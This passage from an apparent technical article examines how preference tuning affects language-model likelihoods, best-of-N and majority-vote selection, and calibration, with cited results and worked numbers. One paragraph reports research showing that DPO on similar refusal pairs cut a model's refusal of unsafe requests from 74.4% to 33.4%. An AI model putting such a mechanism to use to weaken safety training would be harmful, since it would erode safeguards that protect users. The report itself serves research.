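The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO. In the run they describe in most detail, with Pythia, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the model performed best on held-out data. Training mostly widened the gap in pairs already ordered correctly. Some pairs were almost impossible to correct. In one, a user asking about a privacy service says they will check its reviews. Raters preferred a long paragraph of further advice to the reply "You're welcome." The starting model gave the short reply more than 10¹⁹⁸ times the probability of the long one.

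A tuned model can write better answers while still ranking other people's answers badly, so low ranking accuracy doesn't mean that the tuning failed. Early in the Pythia training, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of outputs that a GPT-4 judge preferred. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while that share fell.

### When both responses become less likely

In the last row of the DPO example, both responses are less likely than before, yet the loss is the lowest in the table. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, which occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses. The lost probability must go to other texts, which may be just as good or much worse.

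They produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless, because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

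In their explanation, a model scores the next token by comparing a vector for the text so far with a vector for each token. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including much of their negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes". The more similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose.

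Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, the model refused 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many of those cases.

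Displacement also affects the likelihood ratio. After the training on "No" and "Never", "Yes" has a high ratio of tuned to starting likelihood, although nobody preferred it. The ratio equals the reward only for an ideally tuned model, and otherwise measures how much training changed a response's likelihood, whatever the reason.

### Selecting with the ratio

In tests with labelled pairs of responses, the ratio is still a better guide than the tuned likelihood alone. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested models trained with DPO on four sets of preferences. The better response had the higher tuned likelihood between 44.6% and 54.4% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. The ratio of the tuned likelihood to the starting model's was significantly more accurate, and it also beat ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences.

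*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found the opposite for Reddit summaries. The ratio from DPO was less accurate on held-out pairs than a reward model trained on the same comparisons in the same order, across three model sizes and four random seeds. One suggested reason is that DPO has to adjust the probability of every token, while the reward model's training loss applies only to the end token. It is unclear from these two results which method learns more from the same data.

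Strong reward models trained on other data clearly outperform the ratio on harder pairs. In *RewardBench* (2024), the ratio from a 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model was right on 97.5% of ordinary chat pairs, compared with 96.9% for ArmoRM, a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model. On hard chat pairs, many of which differ only subtly, the ratio was right 56.1% of the time and ArmoRM 76.8%. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether scores generalise to people with different preferences. The ratio from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model picked the better of two responses in 55.4% of cases and the best of several in 31.1%, compared with 68.0% and 46.6% for a reward model of the same size.

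Another approach is to change the training so that the tuned likelihood needs no correction. *SimPO* (2024) points out that DPO trains the ratio of the tuned model's likelihood to the starting model's, although the tuned model generates text from its own likelihood alone. SimPO therefore drops the starting model and uses the average log-likelihood per token as the reward. With a sum instead of an average, training would have to inflate the probabilities of longer preferred responses to lift them above shorter rejected ones. Like SLiC and BRIO, SimPO calibrates likelihood to quality, but it uses preferences instead of similarity to a reference text.

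### Fewer continuations to choose from

Preference tuning also concentrates probability on fewer continuations, which affects any method that selects among samples. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with the branching factor, *e* raised to the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at each step.

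In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the tuned models' branching factors were typically two to five times smaller than those of the base models. The difference could be larger at the start of an answer, for example 1.2 for the tuned model and 12 for the base model. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 62 billion equally likely openings and the tuned model about six. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually fell as the answer went on.

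With fewer plausible tokens, the sampling method matters less. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and turned off top-p truncation on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of its tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Smaller models were more sensitive, and even the tuned Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%.

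For short answers, likelihood best-of-N adds little when tuning has concentrated probability on one answer. If a tuned model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, ten samples are all identical 35% of the time, and at least one is almost certain to be that answer, so selecting the most likely sample almost always gives the same result as greedy decoding. Long answers still vary, because even with a branching factor of 1.2, a 500-token answer has the equivalent of about 10³⁹ equally likely versions, and two samples will hardly ever match word for word. Their likelihoods will also differ, but those differences still reflect both reward and the starting model's probabilities.

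Preferences also don't account for all the concentration. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on a story-writing task after each training stage of OLMo-2, a family of open models. Training on example answers reduced it by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter version and 14.9% in the 13-billion-parameter version, while DPO reduced it by 20.5% and 25.6%. The researchers suspect that tuning largely steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's own predictions are already narrow. To test this, they had a small tuned model supply single words wherever a large base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor fell. A continuation can therefore be very likely under a tuned model because it follows a familiar format, even if no rater preferred it to an alternative.

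## Reasoning tasks: the most likely of N samples against greedy decoding

Researchers compared likelihood with people's preferences among summaries and chat replies. With mathematics problems, they can instead test whether the more likely of several solutions is more often correct. Correctness and preference can disagree, because a program that checks the final number accepts a terse, badly explained solution if that number is right, while a reader might prefer a clear explanation that ends in a mistake.

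Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a range of models and tasks in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, first posted in December 2024. They started by observing that models often seem better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Similarly, a model can quickly compute the likelihood of a finished text, but no known efficient method always finds its most likely text. If likely solutions also tend to be correct, a developer could improve a model's answers without outside feedback by drawing many solutions and keeping the most likely one. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening.

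### Fifty samples against one greedy answer

For each question, the researchers took these steps:

1. Show the model one worked example, so that it reasons step by step and gives its answer in the right format, followed by the question.
2. Draw 50 solutions at temperature 1, each up to 512 tokens long.
3. Keep the solution with the highest summed log-likelihood under the same model.
4. Check its final answer, and compare the accuracy with that of greedy decoding.

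The experiments used seven general models, all trained to follow instructions and weak by current standards. The six tasks were MATH (fairly hard mathematics problems), GSM8K (school word problems), ProntoQA (true-or-false logic questions), and college biology, physics and chemistry questions from MMLU. The table shows the change in accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of greedy decoding, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as +10.

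| Model | MATH | GSM8K | ProntoQA | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | +0.7 | −2.8 | +17.0 | −4.2 | +4.5 | +3.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | +9.9 | +4.1 | +3.2 | +5.9 | +6.0 | −0.9 |
| Phi-3 Small | −0.2 | +4.0 | −6.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −9.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium | −2.1 | −4.4 | +1.8 | −1.5 | +3.3 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +26.1 | +10.5 | −1.1 | +11.8 | +28.6 | +10.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −7.1 | −2.6 | +3.0 | −14.9 | +126.7 | +6.7 |
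| GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −11.8 | −10.4 | −0.6 | +6.7 | −7.0 |

The most likely of 50 samples beat greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 combinations, and the median change was +1.6%. Physics was the only task on which every model gained. Mistral-7B gained on five tasks, while GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 Medium each lost on four.

Some of these results need careful interpretation. The large gain for Llama-3.2-3B in physics started from a greedy accuracy of 14.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so greedy decoding was probably failing in some unusual way, such as not giving a readable answer. Selection raised accuracy only to about 33%. On ProntoQA, greedy accuracy was between 47% and 59%, close to chance. The physics and chemistry sets have only about 100 questions each, so one question changes accuracy by about a percentage point and the smallest differences mean little.

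The most likely of 50 samples was more accurate than a single sample at temperature 1 for every model and task. Choosing by likelihood therefore improved accuracy, but often not enough to match greedy decoding.

### How much a single sample loses to greedy decoding

Selection has to close the gap between an average sample and greedy decoding, and the size of that gap depends on the task. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 plain samples at temperature 1, using GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. The table averages the scores of the seven models.

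| Benchmark | What it scores | Greedy | Average sample | Models for which greedy was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programs that pass tests | 60.3 | 44.5 | 7 of 7 |
| GSM8K | Correct final numbers | 74.9 | 71.1 | 7 of 7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Correct choices | 63.6 | 62.8 | 6 of 7 |
| MixEval | Mostly short factual answers | 76.5 | 75.8 | 5 of 7, with one tie |
| Arena-Hard | A model judge's preference | 32.7 | 28.9 | 6 of 7 |
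| AlpacaEval 2 | A model judge's preference | 26.5 | 26.9 | 1 of 7 |

The loss was largest for code, where one wrong token can break a program. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of HumanEval problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. Very rare errors are enough to cause a gap of this size. If each token of a 200-token program has a 0.3% chance of being an error that breaks the program and that greedy decoding would avoid, only 55% of samples will have no such error (0.997²⁰⁰). Sampling would then solve about 32% of problems (0.585 × 0.55).

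On GSM8K, sampling instead of greedy decoding lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by only 0.7 points but Qwen2-7B's by 11.5. Qwen2-7B answered one question correctly with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 samples for that question were wrong.

AlpacaEval is the exception. Its focus on preference instead of correctness can't fully explain this, because a model also judges Arena-Hard, where greedy decoding usually won. Song and colleagues point to the mix of tasks. More than half of Arena-Hard concerns coding and debugging, while half of AlpacaEval consists of requests for information, and its questions are easier. Their results on WildBench, a set of real users' requests that a model also judges, support this. Llama-3-8B scored 42.2 with greedy decoding and 42.4 with sampling on creative tasks, but 24.1 and 16.0 on coding. Sampling seems to do little harm when many different answers are acceptable,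 however they are scored, and much more when most departures from the best answer are errors.

### Why 50 samples may not reach the greedy text

Selection by likelihood also has difficulty with likelihood itself, because the most likely of 50 samples can be far less likely than the greedy text. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the tokens of a sampled solution have an average log-probability of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, and treat the tokens as independent. For a solution of 200 tokens, the total averages −100. Its standard deviation grows with the square root of the length:

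$$0.9 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 12.7$$

If the samples' total log-probabilities follow a normal distribution, the highest of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, at about −71. Greedy decoding avoids improbable tokens. If its tokens have an average log-probability of −0.2, the greedy text totals −40. A sample would have to be 4.7 standard deviations above the mean to match that, which happens about once in 800,000 samples.

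Drawing more samples brings diminishing gains. In this example, the first ten samples raise the score of the most likely one by about 20, to about −80, and the next forty add only 9. The most likely of 20 samples scores about −76, and the most likely of 1,000 about −59. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, both the likelihood of the chosen answer and its accuracy usually levelled off at around 10 to 20 samples. The method therefore needs fairly little compute, but a developer can't expect a few hundred more samples to improve poor results much.

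Real tokens are not independent, which can narrow the gap. A solution that starts with an unusual method may stay hard to predict for many tokens, while one that starts with a standard method stays easy to predict, so the totals vary more. If the standard deviation were 25 instead of 12.7, the most likely of 50 samples would score about −44, close to the greedy text. The calculation therefore shows only that the most likely sample can be less probable than the greedy text by a wide margin.

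Short answers also narrow the gap in log-likelihood. Huang and colleagues tested an eighth model, a version of Llama 2 trained for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The average log-likelihood of the selected answer stayed within about 3 of the greedy answer's, whatever the number of samples. For some models on MATH, the gap was over 100 when there were few samples. On the Game of 24, the most likely sample was more accurate than greedy decoding.

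Huang and colleagues also prove that greedy decoding always finds the mode, the most likely complete text, when the mode has a probability above one half. The probability of a text can't exceed the probability of any of its tokens given the ones before it, so each token in the mode must also have a probability above one half, and greedy decoding will pick it. This guarantee didn't apply in the earlier example with two possible first tokens, where greedy decoding missed a mode with a probability of 0.36.

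For sampling, the number of samples needed depends on how probable the mode is. To find it with a chance of failure of at most ρ, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{P(\text{mode})}$$

samples. A mode with a probability of 1% takes 300 samples for a 5% risk of missing it. If the mode were a text with a log-likelihood of −40, the formula would require about 7 × 10¹⁷. For long solutions, keeping the most likely of 50 samples is therefore nothing like finding the mode. The method picks the least surprising of 50 ordinary texts, which also protects it from the degenerate modes that exact search finds in translation.

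### Short answers that win on total likelihood

In the example above, greedy decoding beats the samples as long as every text has 200 tokens. Now suppose that one of the samples skips most of the reasoning and gives its answer after 60 tokens, with the same average of −0.5 per token as any other sample:

| Text | Tokens | Average per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sample | 200 | −0.50 | −100 |
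| Most likely of 50 full-length samples | 200 | −0.36 | −71 |
| Greedy text | 200 | −0.20 | −40 |
| Short answer | 60 | −0.50 | −30 |

The short answer has the highest total, even above the greedy text, although its tokens are no more predictable than those of a typical sample. If ranked by the average, it would tie with the typical sample for last place.

Drawing more samples makes this more likely. If 5% of a model's samples are short answers like this one, ten samples include at least one 40% of the time, and fifty samples do 92% of the time. If skipping the reasoning makes an answer less reliable, accuracy can fall as N grows.

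Huang and colleagues found such declines in some cases, and identified a bias toward short responses as one of two causes. Their example is GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where the selected answers were too short to benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Results with other scores support this explanation. Selecting by summed log-likelihood lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 11.8% relative to greedy decoding, while selecting by the average per token raised it by 1.2%.

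The other cause they give is a weak model, whose likelihoods carry little information about which answer is right. Their example is Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 14.9% in biology with the sum and 12.7% with the average, so length explains little of that loss. But weakness does not predict the losses across the table. Selection by likelihood gained in all six combinations of model and task where greedy accuracy was below 47%, and in only two of the six where it was above 80%. This is partly arithmetic, since a low starting point leaves more room for improvement and makes any gain larger in relative terms. Still, the pattern suggests that selection by likelihood helps most where greedy decoding performs badly.

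The same preference for short answers appears in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) by Wang and Zhou. They had a model start its answer with each of the ten most probable first tokens and then continue greedily. In one question, someone has 3 apples, their father has 2 more than that, and the model must say how many they have in total. The greedy answer was "5 apples", while another start led the model to work out that the father has 5 and the total is 8. Ranking the ten answers by summed log-likelihood gave lower accuracy on GSM8K than greedy decoding. Ranking by length-normalised log-likelihood did somewhat better than greedy decoding, and ranking by how clearly the model favoured the tokens of the final answer did much better than either.

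*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced Codex, a GPT model trained on public code. When the researchers could submit only one of many sampled programs, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token did better than choosing at random, while choosing the one with the highest total log-probability could do slightly worse than random. A version further trained on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, the program with the highest average was correct for 44.5% of the problems, and at least one program was correct for 77.5%. This fits Askell and colleagues' finding that the average ranks code about as well as a preference model does, but for 33% of the problems, choosing by the average missed a correct program that was among the samples.

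### Correct answers were more likely

Huang and colleagues also plotted the log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect samples for Phi-3.5 Mini on MATH, GSM8K and ProntoQA and for Mistral-7B on MATH. Correct samples had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones, except perhaps on ProntoQA, where the difference was hard to see. Even so, selecting the most likely sample failed to beat greedy decoding in 18 of 42 cases.

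Like the correlation for single Llama 2 texts, the plots combine the answers to many questions, while a developer has to choose among answers to one question. Here is an invented case with 100 samples for each of two questions, in which likelihood carries no information about which answer to a given question is right:

| Question | Log-likelihood of every sample | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
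| Easy | −40 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard | −120 | 20 | 80 |

Over both questions, the correct samples average −55 and the incorrect ones −111. Choosing by likelihood gains nothing on either question, despite this wide gap. A score like this could still help with other tasks, such as deciding which questions to pass to a person.

The real plots probably mix both effects. The most likely of 50 samples always beat a single sample, so likelihood must carry some information about which answers to the same question are correct. It is hard to tell how much from the plots alone, but the gains over greedy decoding suggest that the amount is modest for many models.

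### Averages and votes

Huang and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing among the same 50 samples. One used the length-normalised log-likelihood. The other was majority voting, which takes the final answer from each solution and returns the most common one. Both usually did better than the sum:

| Method of choosing | Combinations in which it beat greedy decoding | Median change in accuracy |
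|---|---|---|
| Highest summed log-likelihood | 24 of 42 | +1.6% |
| Highest average per token | 32 of 42 | +3.1% |
| Majority vote | 40 of 42 | +10.8% |

The average gave a better result than the sum in 28 combinations and the same result in one. Majority voting beat the sum in 36. Converting some of the changes back to ordinary accuracy shows what they meant in practice:

| Model and task | Greedy | Highest sum | Highest average | Majority vote | At least one of 50 correct |
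|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 23.0% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 39.6% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 58.2% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 68.4% | 93.8% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, MATH | 67.6% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 80.7% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 70.3% | 62.0% | 71.1% | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Phi-3 Medium, GSM8K | 86.7% | 82.9% | 85.2% | 92.0% | 98.3% |

Averaging does not reliably fix the problem. It improved GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K but removed most of Phi-3.5 Mini's gain on MATH. Averages have their own bias, towards texts padded with predictable tokens (see the first section).

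Majority voting works differently because it scores an answer instead of a text. For a solution *y*, it estimates the total probability of every solution that ends in the same answer:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{y' \text{ with the same final answer as } y} P(y')$$

Different derivations of a correct answer therefore add up, instead of competing as different wordings of a good translation do. The vote also doesn't depend on the likelihood of any one text, so neither the length of a solution nor an odd choice of words counts against it. (A developer can also weight each vote by the solution's probability, which brings likelihood back in.)

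Voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common one. With Phi-3 Small, voting lowered accuracy by 14.4% on ProntoQA and by 9.4% in chemistry. It also needs answers that a program can compare. Huang and colleagues left it out for the Game of 24, where different expressions can all be right. Voting also has no direct use for choosing the essay people would like best.

The last column of the table shows how much a better selection method could improve accuracy. For Mistral-7B on MATH, at least one sample was correct for 81.9% of the questions, but the most likely sample was correct for only 29.0%. The column is less informative for the other tasks because they have only two or four options, so 50 blind guesses would almost always include the right one.

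A reward model can recover part of this difference. In their 2024 preprint, Song and colleagues sampled repeatedly from Llama-3-8B and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, eight samples were enough to beat GPT-4-Turbo. The reward models still fell far short of a perfect selector, which would pick a correct answer whenever the samples included one. Reward models also use information that likelihood does not, the human preferences in their training data. Training on these preferences can help a model find correct answers, although preference and correctness are not the same.

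### Agreement between programs

Voting in its simple form doesn't work for code, because two correct programs rarely match token for token. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, extended the idea to partial agreement. They illustrate it with three programs that should remove certain characters from a string:

- The first removes the characters but returns a list instead of a string.
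- The second returns a string but removes nothing.
- The third removes the characters and returns a string.

No two of the three programs behave identically, so a vote over whole programs would be a tie. But the third program matches the first on removing characters and the second on returning a string, so it has two matches while the others have one each. It wins even though it is the only correct program, because the other two have different errors.

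In practice, a developer doesn't know which properties to compare, so Jain and colleagues used a simple substitute. They count the distinct tokens that two programs share, and score each program by its average overlap with the others. This resembles minimum Bayes risk decoding with token overlap as the utility, and has a similar weakness, since a program will score well if it makes the same mistake as most of the other samples.

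Likelihood can still contribute to such a score. Jain and colleagues describe average log-probability as a common way to rank generated text, and one version of their method uses the model's probabilities. In that version, shared tokens count for less if the model gave them low probability, and the final score depends partly on the average log-probability of the whole program. They report that this version ranks outputs much better than average log-probability alone.

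### Training a model on its own most likely answers

Drawing 50 samples for every question is expensive, so Huang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to produce the selected answers directly. They drew 50 samples per prompt, kept the most likely, and trained the model further on these. They then drew single samples from the trained model and compared their accuracy with the original model's greedy decoding:

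| Model and task | Relative change in accuracy | Change in log-likelihood under the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, MATH | +19.2% | +48.3 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, ProntoQA | +12.5% | +5.6 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, GSM8K | +1.8% | +1.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +8.9% | +5.7 |

In all four cases, ordinary samples from the trained model were more accurate than the original model's greedy answers and, on average, more likely under the original model. This confirms that greedy decoding does not find the most likely solutions, and that a model can learn to find them more often. Some of the increase in likelihood could come from shorter answers, though, because the likelihoods are sums of token log-probabilities, which fall with each added token.

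The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task that had already done well with selection among samples, and reported the best version of each model during training. The result for Mistral-7B was also unstable, with an uncertainty of 5.6 points. The +19.2% for Phi-3.5 Mini on MATH is larger than the +9.9% in the earlier table, even though the researchers say that the trained models did not fully match selection among samples. The two results therefore probably come from different sets of questions. On GSM8K, accuracy fluctuated during training, and likelihood predicted it much less well than on the other tasks.

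Another approach they analyse is reinforcement learning with the log-likelihood as the reward. Putting *r(y)* = log *p(y)* into the formula for an ideally tuned model from the previous section gives

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

This is a power distribution, which makes likely texts more likely without putting all the probability on the mode, the single most likely text. A weaker penalty β gives a higher power, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the mode.

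Either kind of training teaches a model to produce what was already likely. If the likely answer is wrong or one that people dislike, the training makes it more common.

### A later comparison with a learned score

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) compared likelihood with a score from a second model, which they trained on worked solutions to tell good reasoning from bad. The good examples were expert solutions and the first model's solutions that reached the expert's answer. The bad examples were the first model's solutions that reached a different answer, and expert solutions to which they had added errors.

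They then used four methods to choose among 2 to 16 samples: log-probability, the learned score, majority voting, and voting weighted by the learned score. With few samples, the learned score alone did best. Voting improved as the number of samples grew, and weighted voting was the best method overall. Log-probability was not the best method with either few samples or many.

The learned score had an advantage because it was trained on correct solutions to similar problems. Fanconi and colleagues' main tests covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions in mathematics, science and medicine. Choosing the best of 16 samples by this score beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points. Likelihood also beat a random sample in all of Huang and colleagues' tests. Beating a random sample does not show that a method would beat greedy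 decoding.

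## GPT-4 and PaLM: what calibration can and cannot do for selection

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the most likely of 50 solutions often did worse than greedy decoding. Correcting the final scores for poor calibration makes no difference when a developer takes the highest one for each question, but it can matter a great deal when the developer adds scores together, compares scores from different models, or accepts only answers above a fixed level of confidence.

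### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurements of how tuning affects calibration. OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the letters A, B, C and D. Over all the options, the expected calibration error rose from 0.007 for the pre-trained model to 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF.

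These errors are averaged over every answer option, so they look smaller than errors for the chosen answer alone. Suppose a model always gives its first choice a probability of 0.95 and splits the other 0.05 evenly among the remaining three options, but its first choice is right only 80% of the time. The error on first choices is 0.15. The other options are each correct about 6.7% of the time but get a probability of about 1.7%, a gap of 0.05. The average gap over all four options is (0.15 + 3 × 0.05)/4 = 0.075, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.074 after post-training. GPT-4's actual calibration curve may have had a different shape, but its error is compatible with serious overconfidence in the chosen answers.

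After RLHF, the model's first choices were about as good as before, but the probabilities it gave them were less reliable. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already found good calibration in Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. It also depended on the format, and the models did best when the prompt listed the options with letters and the answer was a single letter. Without visible options, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of the same answer, as different wordings of a translation do. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both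 accuracy and calibration worse.

### Correcting probabilities with a temperature

Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF models looked badly calibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on several tests. This method is called temperature scaling. It uses the same formula as temperature sampling, but for a different purpose, which is to correct the reported probabilities:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

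Suppose a tuned model gives four options probabilities of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. At a temperature of *T* = 2.5, they become 0.61, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.10. The first choice stays first, but with much lower confidence. To choose *T*, a developer takes questions with known answers and picks the value that gives the correct answers the highest average log-probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) fits *T* this way.

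A single temperature works best when the model is about equally overconfident everywhere. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on to the model to predict a separate temperature for each token. They report that this improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier correction methods on three benchmarks and kept the benefits of RLHF.

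Even a flexible correction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same confidence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to its first choice on every question and is right 70% of the time. A temperature of about 4.1 turns every 0.999 into 0.70. This reduces the calibration error to zero, but the model's confidence is still the same whether it is right or wrong.

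### Base, tuned and reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Many tuned models come close to this extreme. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of measurement as OpenAI on base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers, using four multiple-choice tests. Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation, and point out that rescaling cannot recover information the scores no longer contain.

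Reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave its letter almost all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options at length and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference, but the providers have not published enough detail to test this.

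The probability of the final letter can be a poor guide after a long chain of reasoning, because it is conditional on that particular argument. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions argue for B and 40% for C, and each solution makes its own conclusion 99% probable. Any single solution will then look nearly certain, and one has to draw several solutions to see that the model is close to undecided.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the damage that tuning does to calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes it to preference collapse, in which training on preferences shifts too much probability to one option, and finds that further training on subject knowledge reduces the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines how much of the problem comes from the chat format, since earlier studies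 had tested tuned models only in that format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

There is little recent evidence on how well calibrated the largest commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Detailed studies mostly use open models with up to about 70 billion parameters.

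### Calibration over meanings

The probability of a letter is no help when the answer is a sentence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence over meanings:

1. Show the model five example questions with answers, then draw 50 answers to a new question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one.
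3. Take the largest group as the model's answer, and its share of the samples as the confidence.
4. Over many questions, compare this confidence with how often the largest group is correct.

The procedure amounts to majority voting with a confidence attached to the winning answer. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such tests on models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

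This is surprising, because training only ever rewards the prediction of tokens. Their explanation starts from what miscalibration would cost. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the model puts 70% of its probability on its main answer, which is right 60% of the time. Counting only the choice between the main answer and everything else, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

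If it moved to 60%, the penalty would be 0.673. Training lowers the penalty, so a base model should learn this improvement if it is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is left. They assume that training makes all the easy improvements, and they have only partial theoretical support for this.

The improvement is easy only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers will be distributed, since the first word already favours some answers over others. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but usually not for a long calculation, where the result emerges only as the model works. To test this, researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this distribution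 was easier to predict.

Their theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, because these methods do not minimise the same penalty. Of the three versions of Mistral-7B they compared, the base model and the version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while the version further trained with DPO was much less so.

When base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K's school word problems, they were underconfident. The most common answer was nearly always correct, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. If the right answer got 55% of the votes on every question, majority voting would always select it, even though the model's confidence would be badly calibrated, with an error of 0.45.

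Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about tuned models. They sampled ten long solutions to each scientific or mathematical question from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and found that agreement among the final answers was well calibrated across model families. Differences in the tasks and in how answers were grouped may explain some of the disagreement with Nakkiran and colleagues. Müller and colleagues also relied partly on the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when every confidence is too low or too high. Both studies support the weaker claim that more agreement usually means a better chance of being right. That claim fails when a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples.

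### Taking the highest score

If 60% of a model's answers are right, a score of 60% for every answer can be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a developer choose the best of ten answers because they all have the same score. A score that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one is badly overconfident, with a calibration error of about 0.40, yet the highest-scoring answer is correct whenever the ten include a correct one.

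A correction that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change which sample wins, as with the relabelled confidences in the first section. Taking logarithms, halving every score and passing all the scores through a fitted calibration curve that always rises are corrections of this kind. Dividing each text's log-likelihood by its length can change the winner, because the texts may differ in length.

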